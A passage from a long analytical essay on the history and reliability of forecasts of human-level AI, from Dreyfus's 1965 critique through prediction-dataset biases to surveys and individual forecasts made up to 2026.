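Dreyfus thought people had two other abilities that the programs lacked. One was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems using only the essential operations, but they had sorted the operations themselves beforehand, calling eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that required insight. The other ability was tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither needs an exact distance to understand it.

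He then divided intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's expectation in 1965 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Suitable for computers | Mechanical dictionary in 1954 |
| Informal activity | Natural language, riddles | Out of reach | Most translations understandable by 2014 |
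| Simple formal systems | Checkers, reading typescript | Further progress | Strong checkers play by 1965 |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Very limited success | Chess champion beaten in 1997 |

Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would stall on language and pattern recognition, and he gave good reasons for not generalising from checkers to everyday life. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but when he read Dreyfus's report he found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

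But Dreyfus also went too far. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He thought computers might be near their limits, and that no one could work directly on building intelligent machines until non-digital machines existed. Deep Blue was a digital computer that relied heavily on the kind of brute-force search he considered inadequate for good chess. The language models that now pass for human in five-minute conversations also run on digital computers.

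Muehlhauser gives Dreyfus some leeway because he thinks "digital computer" in the report often means a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. The text partly supports this reading. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including the brain, but he dismissed this as impossible in practice. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described a second early school of AI, which simulated neurons and took learning rather than problem solving as its model of intelligence. The report's objections are much more convincing against programs built from explicit rules than against this second approach, which eventually led to today's language models. Still, anyone who took the report's advice literally would have given up on digital computers too soon.

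### Would a careful reader have believed him?

Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously, and many others in the field ignored it. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which accused Dreyfus of taking his own inability to imagine an algorithm as proof that none could exist. That is a good objection to the claim that computers had reached their limit, but it doesn't rebut the evidence that the field had missed its own deadlines.

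The researchers turned out to be wrong, but a reader in 1965 would have had sensible reasons to side with them over Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues find that, given what people knew at the time, the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. McCarthy and his colleagues had built computers and programming languages, broke the problem into parts, and already knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing, and outsiders who contradict experts are usually wrong.

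Anyone judging the predictions also had to tell good critics from bad ones. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four unpersuasive chapters because Taube never explained why the theorem wouldn't also rule out intelligence in brains.

Muehlhauser tried to imagine how he would have judged the evidence at the time. He thinks he might well have been swept up in the hype if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to Shannon's view, especially after 1965. But he admits that he cannot read Dreyfus's report without knowing what happened over the next fifty years, and that at the time he might have dismissed it or never opened it.

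This is a weakness in his test, because hindsight makes the successful critic easy to pick out. Even without identifying that critic, a careful reader could have seen by the mid-1960s that several short-range predictions had already failed and that the longer-range ones had no method behind them. This was enough to justify a much wider range of dates, but not to show that human-level AI would still be missing sixty years later.

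### Winter, boom and fewer dates

James Lighthill's 1972 review is the best-known criticism of the field, but it came too late to count as foresight. He finished it nearly five years after the deadline for Simon's ten-year predictions, and called it a lay person's view based on two months of study. It appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system, despite frequent disappointments. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which he called building robots.

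McCarthy objected that these categories left no place for AI's main purpose, which was to study problem solving in its own right, whether in people or machines. But he agreed that AI had been "only moderately successful". According to an encyclopedia entry titled *Lighthill report*, Lighthill himself predicted that researchers would abandon the robot-building work within 25 years, but they didn't.

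His review made British academics and funders lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from about 1973, when the US defence research agency also cut its spending. Muehlhauser found that historians disagree. One describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times, because promising applications kept overall funding up.

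The histories agree more on what researchers expected. By the early to mid-1970s most had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and few experts still discussed it as a medium-term prospect. One large collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the AI researcher David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating trends in computing power to a rough estimate of the brain's. The collection is incomplete, so the true number is higher, but the drop in forecasts that gave a date fits the histories.

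The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One called R1 configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Some ambitions were grander, such as Japan's ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that the hype was primarily about useful narrow programs. If he is right, critics shouldn't count the 1980s as a second wave of failed AGI forecasts.

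At a panel in 1984, senior scientists tried to prevent a repeat by warning against inflated expectations. The moderator, Drew McDermott, said researchers should discipline themselves and educate the public to avoid an "AI Winter". A downturn came anyway around the end of the decade, but mainly because expert systems fell short of commercial hopes.

### Questions for a later forecast

The causes of the early failures suggest six questions to ask about any forecast of human-level AI:

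1. Do the methods still work as problems get larger and less tidy, or have they succeeded only on small, well-defined ones?
2. Does success at the most impressive task carry over to other kinds of work?
3. Can the systems do what people find easy, such as seeing, moving about and using common sense?
4. Is there enough computing power, and what is the estimate of the amount needed based on?
5. Does the remaining work need only more effort and money, or also ideas that nobody has had yet?
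6. Does the date come from a method that others can check, and do the forecasters change it when their short-range predictions fail?

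## Have forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away?

Critics of AI forecasts often complain that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Two famous forecasts fit the complaint. In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted human-level AI within twenty years, and in 1970, I. J. Good's central estimate was 24 years away. If most forecasters did the same in every decade, their dates would reflect habit rather than the state of the technology, and there would be little reason to trust current forecasts.

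*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested whether forecasts have always put human-level AI about twenty years away. It used 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers had collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature back to 1950.

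The forecasters had expressed their dates in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If several experts had given their opinions together, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it without correction, because the collection had roughly as many of one as of the other.

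Some statements still required judgement. "Within thirty years" could mean a range that starts now or a date thirty years off, and the two readings are 15 years apart. Single years are easy to compare but omit how sure each forecaster was, so the data can show optimism about dates but not whether any forecaster's range was too narrow.

### About a third of the forecasts

"Always twenty years away" is an exaggeration, because almost two thirds of the forecasters did not put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range was still the most common one, both among experts (21 of 62 forecasts, or 34%) and among journalists, writers and other non-experts (13 of 33, or 39%). Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, and seven forecasters chose dates after 2100.

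Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' cluster weak evidence of a preference for that range. They mention the popular explanation that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work sound relevant, but can't be proven wrong before the researcher's career ends. But the non-experts had no careers in AI to protect, and they chose the range at least as often. Some of the cluster may come from rounding, since people with only a vague idea of a date tend to say twenty or twenty-five years rather than seventeen.

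Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, and saw an "uncanny similarity" between how many years ahead these and the other forecasts had placed human-level AI. They concluded that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed forecasts, and that expertise seemed to add nothing. Sarma and colleagues still cited this result in 2026.

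The similarity between experts' and non-experts' forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that lay people may get their dates from experts, in which case the two groups would agree even if the experts knew a great deal. With only 33 people, a real difference could also easily go unnoticed. If two of the 13 non-experts had picked a different range, the percentages would have been almost identical.

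The disagreement among experts is more damaging. When two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AGI arrives. This is a good reason for a forecaster to widen her range, but not to move her dates later, because the disagreement doesn't show which expert is wrong.

### Why failed forecasts look short

The comparison with past failures has a flaw, which AI Impacts explains with an imaginary case in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 divide evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years. At the end of 2010, AI still hasn't arrived, and someone collects the failures:

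| Year of forecast | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |
| Share of the failures | Half | A third | A sixth |

Suppose forecasters had always chosen each time horizon equally often. The failed forecasts would still include three times as many ten-year forecasts as thirty-year ones, because short forecasts expire first. A critic who looked only at the failures would overestimate how optimistic forecasters were.

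If forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have shorter distances than the full set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two looked alike, which would mean that habits had changed. In the imaginary case, the full set can match the failures only if forecasters in 2010 make at least nine new forecasts, six for ten years, three for twenty and none for thirty. Newer forecasters would have to favour short distances more than older ones did. So the similarity can't show that people have kept making the same forecast.

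The bias would be negligible if the groups of forecasts were a century apart, since even the thirty-year forecasts would expire long before the next group. But in the MIRI collection, forecasts typically look about twenty years ahead, and the typical gap between them is also about twenty years. With only 15 failed forecasts, it is also hard to tell what shape their distribution has.

### The cleaned-up collection

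It is better to compare old forecasts directly with new ones, whether or not they have failed. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single forecasts, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some forecasts that the collectors had missed. The final set had 65 forecasts.

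AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the earliest date by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest date by which it implies that AI is still unlikely. Someone who says "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, a few years later than the 2030 that Armstrong's method gives. Both methods can distort forecasts. Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts would record "obviously before the year 3000" as 3000.

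The correlation between the year of a forecast and the number of years it gave until AI was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Later forecasters therefore tended to put AI slightly further away, but the year of the forecast accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Forecasts from before and after 2000 also had similar spreads. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. Most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, though, so they are weak evidence of how habits changed over half a century.

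The oldest forecasts do look different. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median for the whole collection was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (½ to the sixth power). That calculation assumes the six were independent, which is doubtful because Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. It also assumes that nobody chose 1980 as the dividing line after seeing the data. Respondents to Michie's 1972 survey, however, gave later dates than most modern survey respondents do. The pioneers who published dates were probably more hopeful than later forecasters, but their field as a whole may not have been.

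Even if forecasts had always put human-level AI twenty years away, they would not necessarily be mistaken. AI Impacts mentions that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. Suppose someone gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it doesn't arrive within twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so her median is twenty years away. If twenty years pass without AI and she learns nothing else, her median is still twenty years away. But she should have learned something about the difficulty of the problem from two decades of research, and the wait itself suggests that 3.4% was too high.

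In larger and more recent surveys, researchers' forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in a 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, or 45, 38 and 24 years away. But whether the forecast comes out near twenty years or much further off can depend on which question a pollster chooses. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a distance of 34 years.

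### A small and close-knit sample

The MIRI collection is too narrow to represent AI forecasters in general. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into four categories: 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a tight-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The 29 should probably be 19, because Muehlhauser also says that the three named categories make up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75.

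On that reading, more than a third of the forecasts come from one interview series over two years. Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, but he asked them all roughly the same questions. The futurists discussed the subject with each other on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, so their 18 forecasts are weaker evidence than 18 independent opinions.

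The people who assembled the collection also moved in the same circles as many of the forecasters. They worked under contract to MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists, and MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people from the machine-learning community would have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he found several forecasts that the collection lacked. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in it. That caution applies equally to AI Impacts' 0.13 and Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

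### Do people expect AI just before they die?

Another theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers, and plotted the dates they predicted against the year each would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for every one of them, but Maes did not keep the data.

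Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, turned the idea into a law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity, a point at which superhuman AI changes the world beyond anything people can imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This is weak support for the law, because half is not most and few people reach 100. Expecting something within a long lifetime is also different from expecting it right at the end.

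Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version of the claim, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years either side of the forecaster's expected death. That is barely more than chance would produce, since about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each forecaster's expected death.

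If people expected AI to arrive at the end of their lives, older forecasters would predict it much sooner than younger ones. A 30-year-old would typically say fifty years and a 70-year-old ten. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (-0.017) between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted.

The law may still hold for the technologies that Maes and Kelly studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that downloading a mind might save its owner from death, whereas human-level AI would not do so directly. The law's failure for human-level AI is some evidence that wishful thinking does not drive the forecasts, but people can want AI for reasons other than a fear of dying. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

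### Who gets into the record

Even if every forecaster is honest, a collection of public statements can lean towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons. People tend to say what they think others don't already believe. Those who expect AI within ten years feel more urgency to write about it than those who expect it in a century, and publishers find books that predict it soon more interesting.

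People who collect forecasts can make this worse by recording only one side of a disagreement. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An earlier version of the MIRI collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also included several forecasts of seventy years from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collection counted only those who gave the first answer as forecasters, so the answer options largely determined the date.

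Some predictions of later dates are never recorded. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each expect AI in a different decade of this century and who each write a book about the year 2050. The five who expect AI before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. Someone collecting forecasts from these books would find only five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is around 2050.

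Surveys should suffer less from this, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and they answer anonymously. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one had a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. The group puts the overall difference at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. Both estimates are very rough, partly because Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison. Sotala's short follow-up, *self assessment in expert ai predictions*, compares the MIRI collection with Michie's survey and also suggests that survey forecasts tend to be later than public statements.

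The choice of experts makes a bigger difference. AI Impacts divided the forecasts made since 2000 by the forecaster's field:

| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | About 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median forecast of AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. She offers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people generally do. They may know something that other AI researchers don't yet know. Or the people who choose to work on AGI may be those who already thought it was close. Grace finds it hard to believe that this last effect plays no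 part, but she couldn't use the dates to separate the explanations, because all three would produce roughly the pattern she saw.

If AGI researchers give earlier dates because they know more, other people should move their own dates earlier, but if it is because optimists choose the field, readers should move the researchers' dates later. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the second response and puts the bias at "roughly decades". Its argument supports that figure only as an upper limit, because it reasons that the bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups. The widest gap depends on six people in the "others" category. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers.

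A more recent comparison has the same difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety may have attracted people who already thought AI was important. But the superforecasters had also made predictions about the growth of AI computing power that had already proved wrong, which suggests that some of the gap came from a difference in knowledge. The comparison is harder still because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts.

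### What forecasters stand to gain

Researchers in the early decades of AI had a financial reason to promise quick results. In a 1982 *Fortune* interview quoted by Muehlhauser, Patrick Winston of MIT said that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston was an AI researcher himself, so his admission is much better evidence than a critic's suspicion. But he was talking about claims for AI in general, and didn't say that anyone had invented a date for human-level AI to win a grant.

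Today's AI companies have more at stake, because investors value a company partly by what they expect it to build. An executive who says that AGI is close may raise more money and hire better people than one who says it's forty years off. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up the work and help make the forecasts come true. They also warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so many of them could make the same mistake at once. When forecasters talk to the same people and read the same private results, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

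These interests can also affect the evidence that outside forecasters use. Much of what they know about how far AI speeds up AI research comes from researchers at the leading companies, who have an incentive to emphasise the effect. Sarma and colleagues also report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems found this out only on the day that OpenAI announced a new model's score. A careful forecaster would therefore want someone else to run the test, although OpenAI's involvement doesn't show that the score was wrong.

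Worry that AI will be dangerous, as well as money, can motivate people to give early dates, because few people act on a danger that is a century away. A critic who believes that forecasters exaggerate to raise money therefore has to explain why some people who want companies to slow down give similar dates.

Forecasters can also gain by naming a late date or none at all. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers in such a field risk their reputations by predicting human-level AI soon, and the embarrassment over the 1960s forecasts increased that risk. A late date is also safer because the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Companies also have a reason to avoid early dates if these might persuade governments to regulate them, and a well-known sceptic would lose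 face by conceding that AGI was near.

Nobody has measured how these pressures balance out. Anonymous surveys remove some of them, because respondents' answers can't win them funding or damage their reputations. The 2,778 researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey still gave a median forecast of 24 years for high-level machine intelligence, under a demanding definition. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so it's unlikely that optimists answered more often. The survey can't correct for optimism that led people to become AI researchers.

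## What do today's forecasts say, and how are they calculated?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. HLMI still meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' estimate for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098.

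AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. This is the newest large survey, but it probably misses many of the people who know the strongest systems best, and it predates nearly two years of progress.

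### How much the definition matters

Researchers put HLMI and the full automation of labour 56 years apart, although the two sound like nearly the same event. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years, with HLMI in 2047 and full automation in 2116. Sarma and colleagues suggested that slow deployment or the wording of the questions might explain that gap.

Earlier results suggest that wording explains much of the gap. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart, and the gap then almost halved in under three years. Researchers' estimates of how fast the economy adopts new machines are unlikely to have changed that much, unless they had come to think that AI would speed up its own adoption. More likely, people don't have stable opinions about events a century away. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing the same definition can move a date by 10 to 15 years.

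A forecaster who estimates deployment separately can arrive at a much smaller gap. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. For comparison, he says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

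The dates that surveys report also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within ten years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. Averaging them produces a 50% chance, although neither researcher gave a figure close to that.

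### Panels and crowds

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters and surveyed it about AGI in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

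The date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked how likely this was, and in what year it would happen if it did. The median probability was 80%. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a median year of 2050 if it happens, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The date is also for the panel's agreement, which may come some time after AGI arrives.

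Among experts on the panel who answered both the first and the latest survey, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. An expert could hold that view and still expect AGI to be decades away.

A small survey by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found much earlier expectations. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of the 103 researchers surveyed thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, about two thirds in total. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it hadn't been trained for. It didn't have to do every task or be cheap. With so few respondents, the percentages could easily be off by ten points, but that wouldn't explain the difference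 from the institute's panel.

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus. In late July 2026, its median forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, from about 1,800. Metaculus sets specific tests for each kind of system, and those for the general system include robotics. These tests make it easier to judge whether the event has happened, but a system might pass them all and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

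### Individual forecasters

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His forecast counts only AI that would also be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at the level of top experts has a median of 2030. Ord also calculates that this forecast implies a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later.

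Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, often revises its dates. Its scenario *AI 2027* described the course the group considered most likely, with AGI arriving in 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted an automated coder, a system that can develop software almost entirely on its own, in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, these dates were about four years later than the old model's. The old model relied heavily on AI improving its own software, while the new one accounted for limited supplies of electricity, data centres and chips.

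Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged progress to be about two thirds as fast as in its scenario and moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. But Lee notes that by April Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in 2028, and Todd notes that a later update put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. These revisions went in different directions, so a reader who saw only one could mistake it for a steady trend.

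Company leaders usually give earlier dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said it would almost certainly come no later than 2030. At the Davos meeting in January 2026 he said he expected AI to handle most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months.

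Many of Amodei's employees share his optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

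Anthropic's staff have inside knowledge and a financial interest, and either could push their forecasts towards early dates. They also get more from AI in their own jobs. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of American adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. People who see AI speed up their own work this much may expect it to do the same for everyone else, including in jobs where it helps much less.

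The latest forecasts that give a central date are:

| Forecaster | When made | What should exist | 50% chance by | Stated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Years to centuries in earlier rounds |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 | Not published with the median |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises | 2050, if before 2100 | 20% chance of not before 2100 |
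| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Very broad |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval: about 2029 to 2126 |
| Erdil | About 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Broad in his 2023 forecast |

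### Beside Michie's survey and Simon's deadline

Michie's 1972 survey is best compared with modern surveys of researchers, but the result depends on which modern question matches his. His typical respondent put adult human-level intelligence roughly 42 to 50 years away. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents were much more hopeful about HLMI, putting it 18 years away even though their definition was stricter than his. But they put machines that can do every occupation 74 years away, which is later than Michie's median.

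Unlike Michie's respondents, those in modern surveys give probabilities. When Forethought reproduced the combined curves from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 80% intervals ran from years to centuries. As a group, these researchers don't claim to know which decade AGI will arrive in, though they could still be too optimistic about dates.

Simon's forecast is comparable to those of company leaders. He said machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, and he attached no probability. Amodei expected a similar system in one to three years and "almost certainly" within five, so his forecast is bolder than Simon's about the date and leaves very little room for error. However, he said such a system would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, whereas Simon cited only a few early programs.

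The last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, from October 2026, is just "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich gives no definition, so it's unclear how anyone will score it a year later. Benaich's forecast is even less detailed than Simon's, since Simon at least said what his machines would be able to do. Shane Legg's even odds for 2028 leave more room for error than either forecast.

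### Have the dates stayed the same distance away?

If AI researchers always predicted human-level AI the same number of years ahead, their dates would move later by about one year every year. Their forecast for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, so it would have been 2069 in the 2024 survey, but they gave 2042. Their dates had already moved closer by 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions had stayed almost identical up to that round, so a change in wording is unlikely to explain the earlier part of the shift.

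Metaculus forecasts moved even faster. Forethought cites a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 years away over a five-year period. The forecasts also differ between the two versions of the Metaculus question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives October 2022 medians of 2040 for strong AGI and 2028 for weak AGI.

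| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, HLMI | 2061 (in 2016) | 2042 (in 2024) | From 45 to 18 |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | 2040 (in October 2022) | October 2032 (in July 2026) | From about 18 to 6 |
| Metaculus, weak AGI | 2028 (in October 2022) | August 2028 (in July 2026) | From about 6 to 2 |

The forecast date for weak AGI hardly changed in almost four years, so the expected wait shrank as time passed. If forecasters put strong AGI about five years away in 2025, they expected it around 2030. The July 2026 median was October 2032, so the forecast would have moved about two years later in little more than a year. The size of that shift is uncertain because the 80,000 Hours graph may not use the same measure as the Metaculus list. Even so, the July 2026 median for strong AGI was about eight years earlier than the 2022 median.

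Kokotajlo's forecasts better fit the old complaint that the predicted date keeps receding. A few years ago, his median forecast was 2027 for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. If he gave that date in 2023, it was four years away, and his current median of 2030 is also four years away. However, the two forecasts use different definitions, and two are too few to show a pattern.

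Forecasters who expected AGI early and those who expected it late have also moved closer together. Since 2023 Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier. The policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in the same essay, says that "short" timelines used to mean 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" ones saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30. Many former sceptics now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would once have counted as a short timeline.

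Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction sites and computing models have all moved to earlier dates. It is, but less so than if the three were independent, because the forecasters all saw the release of ChatGPT and the same test results, and many of them read each other's forecasts. The shift shows that they responded to news, so most of them weren't just predicting that AGI was always the same number of years away. They could still have overreacted to the news.

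### Forecasting from computing power

Compute models try to calculate when someone could afford enough computing to build a given kind of AI. Hans Moravec's early forecasts from computing trends were a simple version. Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model, which she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is much more elaborate because it estimates what it would take to train a system as well as to run one. It works roughly like this:

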